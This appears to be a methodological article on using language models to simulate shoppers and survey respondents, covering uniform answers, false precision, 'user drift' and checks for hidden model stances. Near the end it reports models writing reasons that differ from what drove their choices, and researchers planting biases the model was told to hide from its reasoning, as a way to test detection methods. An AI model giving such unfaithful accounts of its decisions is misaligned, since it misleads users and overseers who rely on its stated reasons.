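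Biographies written for the test also did badly in an experiment on disclosure. People disclose more on a casual page than on a professional one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this when given only demographic details. It scored 76, which implies that honest answers were about 11 times as common on the casual page. With biographies written for the test, it scored 1, which implies that honest answers were almost 50 times as common on the professional page. The result reversed because distrust affected only the casual page. One simulated participant wrote of the casual quiz, "I don't know who's asking these questions", but trusted the professional survey.

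On questionnaires, the same kind of biography made simulated people answer almost identically. One item asks whether respondents shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. Of 759 people with biographies written for the questionnaire, 754 gave the top answer on a five-point scale, and only one mentioned not having a shredder. With biographies about general privacy attitudes, 461 gave the top answer and 125 mentioned such a practical obstacle.

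Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average with demographic personas (50.4), while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 59.1 with medium reasoning and 60.0 with minimal. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may give more idealized answers than people do.

They also told the models to answer like a typical person who weighs benefit, trust, effort and risk. Across four models, this raised the average score by 2.55 points. Scores rose by 3.05 points on the experiments and 3.36 on the tests of relationships, but fell by 1.85 on the attitude questionnaires. Near the middle of the scale, 3 points is the difference between no effect and a behavior that is about 1.3 times as common in one condition as in another.

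The instruction to weigh costs and benefits changed the stated reasons more than the choices. In the banner test, the word "benefit" appeared in 61 of 100 explanations, up from 13. The number of participants who declined to disclose rose from 79 to 90.

### Why uniform answers look precise

Li and colleagues ran no significance tests on their scores. They note that answers hardly varied between runs at the low randomness setting they used for most models, so running more simulations could have made almost any difference significant. The problem is general, because the usual formulas count uniform answers as a sign of accurate measurement.

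For a percentage, the standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate) is

SE = √(P(1 − P) / n)

where n is the number of answers. With 200 runs, it is 3.5 percentage points if half of the simulated bus drivers choose the video doorbell and 0.6 points if 0.7 percent do. The stronger the objection, the more precise the study appears.

On the shredding item, for example, the average answer was 4.50 with the more varied biographies (standard error 0.026) and 4.99 with the uniform ones (standard error 0.004). A researcher would need about 50 times as many simulated people with varied biographies to match the precision of the uniform group, even though the uniform group is plainly less believable.

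Uniform answers like those of the simulated Dutch payment-app users are also common in ordinary shopping tasks. In the ramen study, Moon and colleagues compared how many packs people and models bought under each promotion by measuring how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move to match the other. The best model was 1.47 packs away from the human answers, while a forecast that ignored the promotions and repeated the overall spread of human purchases was 0.64 packs away. Across the whole study, asking the models to reason before answering worsened the match with people.

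Running the same prompt more often does not solve this. Sun and Zhang confirm that as the number of runs grows, the share of "video doorbell" answers approaches the model's probability of giving that answer to that prompt. If that probability is 0.7 percent, 10,000 runs will estimate it very accurately, but the figure will still be wrong for real bus drivers if they buy the doorbell far more often.

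Treating each run as a separate person is an error that statisticians call *pseudoreplication*. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares it to counting 40 sentences read by one participant as 40 participants. Lin cites evidence that ignoring such clustering can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one prompt may well be independent samples of what the model does with that prompt, so the usual standard error formula can be correct for questions about that behavior, though it is wrong for questions about people.

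A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to testing language models, shows how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ measures how similar the answers to one prompt are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a researcher writes 20 descriptions of bus drivers and runs each one 10 times, with ρ = 0.8. The design effect is 8.2, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, and the true standard error is nearly three times the naive one. If the aim is to learn about real bus drivers, this correction still understates the uncertainty, because all 20 descriptions go through one model and the formula doesn't account for an objection that the model brings to all of them.

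A shared stance can shrink an effect measured in percentage points, but uniform ratings can make a standardized effect look huge. Psychologists often standardize an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) points out that this inflates the effect when answers barely vary and makes it impossible to calculate when they are all the same. In one of the studies that Park and colleagues repeated, people rated someone who gave an inexpensive item from an expensive category as more generous than someone who gave a costlier item from a cheap category. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations among people in the large replication and 9.25 in GPT-3.5, which is possible only when answers within each group are very uniform.

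The same problem arises when researchers use simulated answers to decide how many people to recruit for a real study. Lin notes that these answers vary so little that a fraction of the necessary number looks sufficient.

Making the answers more varied is not enough to fix the estimated effect. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three models with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled human ones was only weakly related to the accuracy of the simulated treatment effects. Choosing models or prompts for their realism sometimes made the effects less accurate.

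### When a frozen answer passes a check against human data

Comparing a simulated effect with a human one seems the obvious safeguard. But if the human effect is small, a model that never responds to the manipulation will match it. Shao and colleagues worked out when this happens. Researchers often count a simulated effect as a match if it is reliably within some chosen margin of the human effect. A prediction of no effect passes this test whenever

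|b| + 1.645 × SE < margin

where b is the human effect and SE is its standard error. Nobody needs to run a model to check this, since both numbers come from the human study.

Shao and colleagues applied the rule to GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from published American survey experiments, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 matched the human effect in 58 of them, but a constant prediction of zero would also have matched it in 42 of those. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments, because we would expect fewer than two such matches from a model that didn't respond.

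They found the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change, so the environment was already the subject. The model matched three of the four human results about what people intended to do, but predicting no effect every time would have matched all four. In one of the experiments, the message clearly changed people's beliefs about what others think. The change was 0.351 standard deviations among humans and 0.065 in the simulation.

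A model that always refuses the video doorbell would therefore look well validated if the researcher checked it against a human study in which recommendations made little difference. A useful check needs a human experiment in which the recommendation clearly changed people's choices.

It also needs enough human participants. In the group discussion experiment, the human effect was 2.9 facts, with a standard error of 0.81. Simulating more groups doesn't reduce that error, so researchers can't show that an independent simulation matches the human effect to within less than 1.645 × 0.81 = 1.33 facts, almost half of the effect.

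## When the manipulation changes the imagined consumer: confounded effects

An objection that is equally strong in both conditions makes an effect look too small. If the wording of one condition leads the model to imagine a different buyer, the measured effect can even be in the wrong direction.

In another invented study, a researcher tests whether the advertising line "Your video never leaves your home" increases purchases of video doorbells. Both prompts describe the same bus driver, and only the treatment prompt contains the line. The line raises purchases by 10 points in both groups, from 60 to 70 percent among ordinary buyers and from 10 to 20 percent among privacy activists.

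But the persona doesn't specify whether the bus driver is an activist, and the model has to fill this in. Companies might aim such a line at people who worry about privacy, so a model could treat it as a clue about the reader. In this example, the model simulates an activist in 10 percent of runs without the line and 40 percent with it.

| | Ordinary buyers who purchase | Activists who purchase | Share of activists | All purchases |
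|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 60% | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| With the line | 70% | 20% | 40% | 50% |

The totals are 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. Purchases appear to fall by five points, so the researcher drops a line that would have sold more doorbells. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Other amounts of drift would produce other wrong estimates. If the line brought the share of activists to 30 percent, purchases would be 55 percent in both conditions and the line would seem to have no effect. If it removed all the activists, purchases would rise to 70 percent and the effect would seem to be 15 points instead of 10.

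This is *user drift*, in which the background traits of the person the model imagines change between conditions even though the persona text stays the same. The advertising line caused the difference in the model's answers, but the researcher wanted to know how the line affects a given buyer, and the simulation partly replaced one buyer with another. The comparison has therefore lost its internal validity. An equally strong objection in both conditions would not have caused this problem.

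### How a price changed the shop and the shopper

Gui and Toubia described this problem for prices in a paper first posted in December 2023 and later revised. In the first version, they asked GPT-4 how likely a customer was to buy a 12-can pack of Coca-Cola, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4 gave the same answer at $2 and $4. Across 40 kinds of product, a 10 percent price increase reduced the likelihood of buying by only about 1.4 percent, while typical estimates from real sales imply a fall of 18 to 30 percent.

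They then asked the simulated customer what Pepsi cost. The model gave a higher price for Pepsi when the prompt listed a higher price for Coke. The price of Coke also changed the model's answers about what Coke had cost in the past, what it cost in nearby stores and how warm it was outside. In the later version, which used GPT-4o mini, a product's price was also linked to the customer's purchase history and the number of days before the product expired.

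These unstated facts could explain why the simulated customers reacted so little. If other brands and shops are expensive too, an expensive pack of Coke is not such a bad deal.

The follow-up answers don't prove that the model used these facts when it decided, because a person who had to guess the price of Pepsi would also start from the price of Coke. Gui and Toubia found stronger evidence when they stated a fixed price for the competing products in the prompt. Purchases then responded more realistically to the price of the main product, so the unstated prices had probably mattered. None of this involved a moral position, but it shows that a manipulation can change the imagined situation, and it could introduce a moral or political trait in the same way.

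### Why hiding the design causes the problem

Researchers often hide an experiment's design from participants, because people who know what a study is testing may change their behavior. Each person sees one price, for example, and doesn't learn that others saw different ones. This *blinding* doesn't distort the comparison when the participants are people, because their income and habits are already fixed. A model given only "$6" has to infer the background. The price could be part of an experiment, but it could also suggest a richer customer or a store with higher prices in general.

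The same prompt can therefore be read as asking either what a customer would do if somebody set the price at $6 or what customers do in situations where the price happens to be $6. Gui and Toubia write the first as P(Y | do(D)) and the second as P(Y | D), where Y is the purchase, D is the price and "do" marks a price that somebody has set.

A simple equation shows why the answers differ:

Y = βD + U

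Here β is the true effect of the price on purchases, and U is everything else that influences them. Someone who draws a straight line through data on prices and purchases will find the slope

b = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

Cov(U, D) measures how much the other influences move with the price, and Var(D) measures how much the price varies. An experiment sets the price at random, so Cov(U, D) is zero and the slope equals β. In ordinary sales, Cov(U, D) may not be zero. If shops charged more for cola in hot weather, when people want more of it, the second term would be positive and customers would look less sensitive to price than they are. Gui and Toubia argue that models learn mostly from ordinary situations like this and so tend to answer the second question when the prompt leaves both open.

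They also prove that no model can avoid this problem, however capable it is. A model gives one distribution of answers to a given prompt. If the prompt stands for two questions with different correct answers, that distribution must be wrong for at least one of the questions.

The proof is valid, but a model that treated every such prompt as an experiment would still be right for all researchers who run experiments and wrong only for people who want to predict ordinary sales. Gui and Toubia accept that further training could push a model toward one interpretation, but they object that developers can't foresee which question future users will have in mind. A model trained on an experiment with random Coke prices might also wrongly treat the price of Coke as random in a study that varies the price of Pepsi.

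### What goes wrong when the researcher adds details

An obvious remedy is to specify the missing facts. If the prompt fixes the price of Pepsi, the model can't change it.

Gui and Toubia tried this with 500 personas for which GPT-4o mini had generated an age, income, education and other traits. They set the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola at $8.26, Coke's regular price, and varied only the price of Coke. The share of personas who bought changed in steps rather than gradually. Too many simulated customers compared the two prices, whereas some real shoppers never look at the other brand. Psychologists call this *focalism*, meaning excessive attention to whatever a description mentions.

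Further details can also make the predictions worse. In another test, Gui and Toubia gave the model more and more information about each customer and compared the predictions with human purchases:

| Information in the persona | Number of traits | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, including politics and religion | 14 | 0.225 |
| Also how readily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Also patience and attitudes to risk and loss | 19 | 0.148 |
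| Also financial skills and habits, number skills, decision style and minimalism | 24 | 0.184 |
| Also environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
| Also five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant trait more than halved the error, but adding the next 15 reversed most of that improvement. Adding the environmental score increased the error for groceries such as soup and paper towels. This fits the idea that a model applies a stated value too widely, but the increase was small, and the traits were added in only one order, so the same score might have raised the error less if it had been added earlier. A researcher without the human answers wouldn't have known to stop at 15 traits.

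Adding details can even make it less clear what the experiment is testing. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has just read an article about sugar and health and now sees a pack of Coke with its sugar content, its price and a soda tax. A model could interpret this as a test of the price, the article or the sugar label.

### What revealing the design gains and costs

The other remedy is to reveal the design to the model. In the doorbell study, the prompt could add that the shop shows the advertising line to randomly chosen visitors. The line would then carry no information about who is reading it.

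Gui and Toubia tested a simple form of this *unblinding* by describing the price experiment to the model and asking it to predict the overall results. Its predictions still differed from human purchases but came closer than those of the other methods they tried. However, the prompt both revealed the experiment and changed the model's task from answering as one customer to forecasting the experiment's totals. The estimates also changed when the researchers split the experiment into one with prices from zero to normal and another with prices from normal to double. Newer models were more consistent, though not perfectly so.

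*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) reran the grocery experiment on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, keeping the model in the customer's role. All five models failed to reproduce the human pattern of buying less as the price rises when they were given no description of the design, but all five reproduced it after a short introduction explained that the study varied the price over 11 levels. With that introduction, GPT-4o's purchase rate fell steadily from nearly 100 percent at the lowest prices to about 40 percent at double the normal price.

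The models are from 2024 and 2025, but the failure in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 suggests that better reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o often treated a price of zero as a mistake and declined to buy when the prompt had no introduction, but treated the product as free when the introduction was included. Part of the odd demand curve may therefore have come from how the model interpreted the price rather than from a different kind of customer.

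*From Prompts to Constructs* warns that revealing the design may improve internal validity but weaken construct validity, because a simulated person who knows about the experiment may no longer go through the process under study. A simulated customer who knows that the researcher is varying the price may focus on it more than a shopper would. Economics textbooks also predict that demand falls as price rises, so a model could produce this pattern without resembling shoppers in any other way.

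Describing the experimental design to the model was not always enough either. Kong and colleagues also repeated the waiting-time experiment, in which customers can infer a product's quality from how long others are waiting for it. Even with the design described, GPT-4o stopped buying at every wait longer than the shortest in both conditions, which made part of the comparison impossible. The model reproduced the human results only after the researchers also told it how to reason. They say such guidance can come from the original study's explanation of its result. That is acceptable in a replication, but in a new experiment it could give the model the answer the researcher is trying to find.

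Some designs avoid part of the problem by putting both prices in one prompt. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked models to recommend one of two closely matched products (headphones or coffee machines), one of which carried a sales message such as "Only a few left in stock." They raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. The other product's price was visible and constant, so the model had no reason to assume a different one. But a model might still read a higher price as a sign of quality, as Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompt also mentions only "a customer", so a sales message could change the kind of customer the model assumes.

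### The same persona, a different population

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues at Google DeepMind, May 2026) gives a general account of user drift. One of its examples is a test of two AI health coaches, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that uses general terms. The simulated user is a 30-year-old man in both conditions, but the model may write him as a serious athlete in the first to keep the conversation plausible. If the less athletic user of the second coach is more satisfied, that coach may be better, or that user may be easier to please.

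In their notation, A is the condition, with 1 for treatment and 0 for control, and Y is the outcome. X stands for everything about the person, and L for the part of X that the researcher wrote into the persona, such as age and job. If the researcher ran a randomized experiment on people who fit the persona, the average outcome in condition a would be

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX

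Y(a) is what a person would do in condition a, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "given". P(X | L) describes how common each kind of person is among those who fit the persona. E[Y | A = a, X, L] is the average outcome for that kind of person in condition a. The integral adds up these averages over all kinds of people, weighting each average by how common that kind is. If the only kinds are ordinary buyers and activists, the integral is a sum like the one in the doorbell example.

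In a simulation, the average outcome is

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX

Only the weights have changed. P(X | A = a, L) is the mix of people the model imagines after reading both the persona and the condition. In the doorbell example, this mix is 10 percent activists in one condition and 40 percent in the other.

The difference arises because a model reads the persona and then the advertisement before it supplies the person's missing traits and decision. A sentence about the present can therefore change what the imagined person was like in the past. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a simulated experiment as an observational study by default, like a comparison of people who happened to see an advertisement with people who didn't.

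They also show how the error enters the estimate:

true effect = measured effect − drift bias

The drift bias is the change in the average outcome caused by the new mix of people alone. In the doorbell study, raising the share of activists from 10 to 40 percent lowers purchases from 55 to 40 percent without the line, and from 65 to 50 percent with it, so the bias is −15 points either way. Subtracting this from the observed change of −5 points (from 55 to 50 percent) gives the true effect of 10 points. In a real study, the researcher couldn't do this calculation because they can't observe the shares.

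The formula treats the model as if it first chose a person and then answered for that person. Nobody has shown that a model works this way internally. The test that Lin and colleagues propose only compares answers, so it doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Questions that the treatment should not affect

The test uses a *negative control outcome*, a term from epidemiology for a question whose answer the manipulation should not be able to change. For the doorbells, the researcher could ask whether the bus driver belonged to a privacy organization last year, which an advertisement he reads today can't affect. If the share of members differs between conditions, the model has imagined different people.

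A good negative control has to meet two requirements that are hard to satisfy together. The treatment must not affect it in a real experiment, but it must still be related to the hidden traits that influence the main outcome. A question about the bus driver's blood type meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the answer would be unrelated to activism.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference between conditions with the *total variation distance*:

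TVD = ½ × Σ | P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L) |

Z is the answer to the control question, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The distance ranges from 0, when the answers are distributed identically, to 1, when they don't overlap. If all activists, and only activists, belonged to a privacy organization, the distance would be ½ × (|0.4 − 0.1| + |0.6 − 0.9|) = 0.3.

Chance alone pushes this distance above zero, as Lin and colleagues point out. If a persona's answers to a yes-or-no question are evenly split and no drift occurs, 30 runs per condition give an average distance of about 0.10, and five runs give about 0.25. Averaging over many personas doesn't help, because the distance is never negative and the errors can't cancel. Researchers can estimate how much distance to expect from chance by comparing two batches of runs from the same condition.

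The imagined consumer may have changed even if the distance is low. The question may be unrelated to the trait that changed. The model may also describe the consumer consistently but choose inconsistently. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, models correctly reported a neutral preference but still made choices that didn't fit it.

### Adjusting the persona step by step

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues add details to the persona in small batches and check the result each time:

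1. Run each persona many times in both conditions. Ask the main question and the control questions in separate branches of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence another.
2. Calculate the distance for each persona and average it over the personas. Stop if the average is below a threshold that the researcher has set.
3. If it is not, ask the simulated people about further traits after they have read the text for their condition.
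4. For each persona, pool the answers from both conditions and draw one at random.
5. Add the drawn answer to the persona in both conditions, and start again with a fresh conversation.

In the doorbell example, the trait in step 3 might be whether the bus driver is an activist. The model would make 10 percent of the bus drivers activists in one condition and 40 percent in the other, so 25 percent of the pooled personas would be activists. After step 5, each persona would be an activist in both conditions or in neither. The purchase rate would then be 47.5 percent without the line and 57.5 percent with it, and the researcher would recover the correct effect of 10 points.

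The 25 percent share still comes from the model, not from real bus drivers. This does no harm here because the line works equally well on both groups. If it worked only on ordinary buyers, the result would depend on a share the model had invented. Lin and colleagues found that the overall population changed in some respects as they adjusted Gemma 4 31B's personas, which they treat as a separate question of external validity.

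They give three reasons for working in small batches: each round takes computing time, models handle long prompts less well, and every added detail may narrow the population.

### Drift in surveys, books and films

Lin and colleagues tried the method on six models: two versions of Qwen3 30B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. For most models they used 100 personas and 30 runs per persona, and each run covered both conditions. For Gemini they used only 10 personas and 5 runs, so its results are much noisier. Every persona began with just an age and a sex.

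In the first experiment, a survey, the simulated person read one of two statements and then answered whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority for the government. One statement cited national security and strain on public resources, and the other emphasized what immigrants contribute to the economy. The control questions covered citizenship, race, party, political ideology, and the priority of five other issues, such as gun violence and climate change.

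The other two experiments were closer to shopping. A simulated person asked an AI agent for a book or a film, and the agent discussed one of five titles, such as the novel *There There* or the film *Paris, Texas*. The agent was instructed to be biased for or against the title. After several turns, the person rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read or watch it. The control questions were about citizenship, race, party and ideology, and whether the person had heard of the title.

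Before any adjustment, answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions in many models and settings. In the survey, most models drifted by a similar amount, but Gemma 3 4B drifted much more. With films, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-OSS hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring what a person is like. The film results fit this explanation, but the survey results don't, because Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, drifted most.

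They then added traits to the personas in a fixed order. They started with region, income, education and marital status, followed by religion and how often the person attended services. They then added 20 questions specific to the experiment, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, or how many books they read in a year.

In the survey, the first four traits increased the drift in several models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, even though many researchers rely on this kind of information when they write personas. Religion then reduced the drift in many models, and the targeted questions reduced it further until it leveled off. Because the order never changed, it's unclear how well the targeted questions would have worked without the demographics before them.

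Drift fell clearly for Gemma 4 in both the book and film experiments, for Gemini and Gemma 3 with books, and for both versions of Qwen3 with films. It changed little in other cases, mainly with GPT-OSS.

The measured effects of the statements and recommendations also shifted during the first rounds and then stabilized. This matters more than the control questions, since drift in a trait such as party would be harmless if the trait didn't affect the outcome. Here the estimates did depend on the missing traits. A stable estimate can still be wrong if the persona omits an important trait. Lin and colleagues also tested only internal validity, so their results don't establish that the adjusted effects are closer to those in people.

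Gemini's survey result was different, with an effect that started near zero and ended at zero. Lin and colleagues think this is most likely because Google trains Gemini to stay neutral on sensitive topics. If so, the result reflects a fixed stance that hides an effect rather than a change in the imagined consumer.

The survey was about immigration, so political differences between the simulated people don't show that values spill over into a neutral choice. The choices in the book and film experiments were closer to neutral, but some of the books were about war or politics. In the book experiment, some models' answers to the demographic and political control questions differed little between conditions even when the measured effect kept changing, so something else about the readers or their conversations had presumably changed.

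### Drift or a real effect?

An advertisement can also change the person who reads it. "Your video never leaves your home" might remind an ordinary buyer that video sometimes does leave the home. If that buyer starts to worry and keeps the plain doorbell, the worry is part of the advertisement's effect, and the researcher should not remove it.

Suppose that the buyers in both conditions are ordinary ones, and that 60 percent buy the video doorbell without the line. The line makes one buyer in five worry about privacy. Only 20 percent of the worried buyers buy the doorbell, compared with 70 percent of the others. Total purchases with the line are 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent, so the line has no effect on sales. A researcher who mistook the worry for drift might write "not worried about privacy" into both personas. The simulation would then show a gain of 10 points, even though the line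 would not change real sales.

Whether a difference between conditions is a confound or a reaction to the treatment depends on timing. If simulated people who see different advertisements also differ in whether they belonged to a privacy organization last year, the advertisement can't have caused that difference, so the model has imagined a different person. Worry on the day, however, could be a reaction to the advertisement. This is easy to overlook with the adjustment method, because researchers ask for the additional traits after the simulated person has seen the treatment.

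Some of the questions that Lin and colleagues used for adjustment have this weakness. In the immigration survey, they asked whether US borders are currently secure, and a real person might well answer differently after reading a statement about border security. In the book and film experiments, they asked about the person's mood that day, which a gloomy recommendation could affect. Fixing such answers in both conditions may remove part of a real effect along with the drift. Some of the control questions are doubtful for the same reason. A statement about national security could change how urgent a real person thinks terrorism is, and Lin and colleagues warn that the more targeted control questions may respond to the treatment.

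An advertisement can't change a person's race or citizenship, but these traits may be too remote from the choice to reveal drift. For less clear cases, such as political ideology or having heard of a book, a small randomized experiment can show whether the advertisement changes real people's answers too. If it does, the question is not a negative control, and a similar change in the simulated answers may be realistic.

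## Detecting imported stances in a study

In the video doorbell example, a friend's recommendation raised sales by only half a point, and the researcher suspects that an objection to surveillance hid a larger effect. No published study appears to have applied every check described here to a neutral choice, so the procedure draws on research on persuasion, loan decisions and everyday shopping. It doesn't cover traits that spread to unrelated choices, which require a pair of questions, or changes in the imagined buyer, which require a negative control outcome.

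### The model's stance without a persona

The researcher can start by removing the persona and the recommendation and asking the model about each product. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) took a baseline of this kind before simulating how social media users influence one another. Four models rated 55 policy statements with no persona, no starting opinion and no posts to read. There were seven possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the score used the probability that the model gave to each:

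score = (1/6) × Σ k × p(k)

Here k is the number of the answer, from 0 to 6, and p(k) is the probability of that answer. A score of 0 means complete disagreement and a score of 1 means complete agreement.

For the doorbells, the statement could be "A video doorbell is a good choice for a family home", with a matching statement about the plain doorbell. Each statement also needs a negative version, because some models answer "agree" to almost any statement. The researcher should keep the separate probabilities as well as the score. A model that puts 75 percent on "strongly disagree" and 25 percent on "strongly agree" scores 0.25, and so does one evenly split between "somewhat disagree" and "lean to disagree", but the second model may be much easier to persuade.

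The baseline was informative in the persuasion study. When two simulated persuaders argued opposite sides, the other users' average opinions ended up much closer to the model's baseline than when one persuader worked alone. But the study used statements about policies such as gun control and carbon taxes, which call for an opinion, and its models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) are no longer current.

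A baseline can't show that the stance affects purchases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in concrete situations. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general and concrete questions by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of this gap probably comes from the questions, since an opinion about people in general doesn't determine what one person prefers. In one pair, the model was first asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then told that it was Peter and asked which of two women he liked.

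A low score for the video doorbell is therefore a reason to look further, but a high score doesn't rule out a problem. Gu and colleagues also warn that a model tends to stay consistent with what it said earlier in a conversation, so the baseline questions and the shopping task should be in separate conversations.

### Products that differ only in the camera

The original study offered a plain doorbell for $25 and a video doorbell for $60, so a refusal of the video doorbell could have been about the price. In a better design, every simulated bus driver chooses between the plain doorbell and a $60 one. The $60 doorbell has a camera in one condition and a different extra, such as a ten-year battery, in the other. The rest of the description stays the same.

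Published shopping experiments offer some examples of how to do this. Cherep and colleagues paired products with equal ratings and similar prices, and used 50 pairs in each set of experiments. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* described every version of a product with the same list of attributes, so versions of a knife could differ in blade material but not in the style of their descriptions.

Product order also matters, since Buecheler and colleagues found a strong bias toward the product listed first. Showing each pair in both orders removes this bias from the average, but the researcher should still report the two orders separately, because a model that always picks the first product would choose the $60 doorbell in half the runs, with or without a camera, and would look neutral.

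Running the same persona in both conditions allows a paired analysis. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues used this method to test seven models on job, loan and university applications, changing one feature of each application and counting how often the decision flipped. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

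They used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both decisions were the same. If the feature has no influence, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The letters b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Suppose 400 bus drivers each choose once in both conditions. Sixty buy the $60 doorbell when it has the battery but not when it has the camera, and 20 do the reverse. Then z = 40 / √80 = 4.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96, and the camera has lowered purchases by 10 percentage points.

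This result would show that the camera affects the choice, but not why. A simulated bus driver may simply find a camera less useful than a long-lasting battery. Comparing a wildlife camera, which films foxes, with a dashboard camera, which films other drivers, can help separate the explanations. If the model avoids only the cameras that record people, an objection to surveillance is a more likely reason than a dislike of gadgets.

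The versions may also differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model write the versions for their study, a quality check by a second model rejected 42 percent of the features they had planned to test.

They also tested their method on biases they had planted. They secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize a feature and to keep this out of its reasoning, and the method detected 34 of the 40 biases. The doorbell researcher can do the same by telling the model to avoid cameras without admitting it. If the procedure misses this planted objection, its failure to find a natural one is only weak evidence that none exists.

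### How many runs, and how many products

The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues detected were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, so a researcher may want to be able to detect a shift of 5. For two separate groups of runs, the number needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The p's are the purchase rates in the two conditions. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift. For rates of 50 and 55 percent, this gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 = 1,562, or about 1,600 after a small correction for counting whole purchases. Detecting a 10-point shift takes only about 390 runs. With 200 runs per condition, as in the original doorbell study, the smallest shift a researcher could reliably detect around 50 percent is about 14 points.

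Pairing can greatly reduce the sample needed if the same persona usually makes the same choice in both conditions. If 10 percent of the pairs flip one way and 5 percent the other, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point difference. Pairing doesn't reduce the sample if the answers in a pair are no more alike than answers from two unrelated personas.

To show that the objection hides the effect of the recommendation, the researcher has to run the $60 doorbell with and without the camera, and run each version with and without the recommendation. If the recommendation raises the purchase rate by 20 points without the camera but only half a point with it, the camera is suppressing the recommendation's effect. Detecting a 5-point difference between two such effects takes about 3,100 runs in each of the four conditions when purchase rates are near 50 percent, or roughly 12,600 in total.

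All these figures assume that the researcher wants to know about the exact products and personas in the prompts. To draw a conclusion about cameras in general, the researcher also has to allow for differences between products. If the camera's effect varies between product pairs with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √(τ² / m + 2p(1 − p) / n)

where m is the number of product pairs, n is the total number of runs per condition and p is the purchase rate. More runs of the same prompts reduce only the second term. The table assumes that τ is 10 points, p is 50 percent and n is 1,600 in every row.

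| Product pairs | Runs per pair in each condition | Smallest average shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 28 points |
| 5 | 320 | 13 points |
| 20 | 80 | 8 points |
| 80 | 20 | 6 points |

With a single pair, the researcher couldn't estimate τ and might mistake the model's response to one doorbell's peculiarities for an objection to cameras. The same reasoning applies to personas, so a better use of 1,600 runs would be to combine 20 product pairs with 80 different bus drivers and run each combination once per condition.

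### Coding the written reasons

If the camera lowers purchases, the model's written reasons may suggest why. The researcher asks for a short explanation in every run. For each topic, such as price, usefulness, privacy or distrust of companies, coders should record whether the explanation leaves it out, mentions it but sets it aside, or gives it as a reason for the choice.

The explanations will mention the camera, so coders can't be blind to it, but the researcher can hide the final choice from them. At least two people should code the same sample and compare results. In the loan and hiring study, two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 on 100 samples. GPT-5 mini coded the rest. Its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.67, and it tended to code reasons where the human coders found none.

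Comparing how often explanations mention privacy is more useful within the camera condition than between conditions, because a camera would make real shoppers mention privacy more often too. If 80 percent of the simulated drivers who refuse the camera mention privacy and 10 percent of those who buy it do, the topic is at least connected with the choice. If the figures are 80 and 78 percent, the model probably brings up privacy whatever it chooses.

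Even a strong connection is weak evidence by itself, because models can make a choice for one reason and write down another. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where changing the applicant's religion had flipped its decision. In the rest, it gave other reasons, such as calling the same level of debt too risky in one version and acceptable in the other. Similarly, the models that chose weekend activities by preference called the pick random. The persuasion study also found a gap between text and measurement. The simulated users' scores moved, but only 12.4 percent of their messages softened an earlier position and 0.18 percent reversed one.

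Models trained to reason at length may not be more open about the stances that affect their choices. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a related model without that training and found that both mentioned the tested features about equally often.

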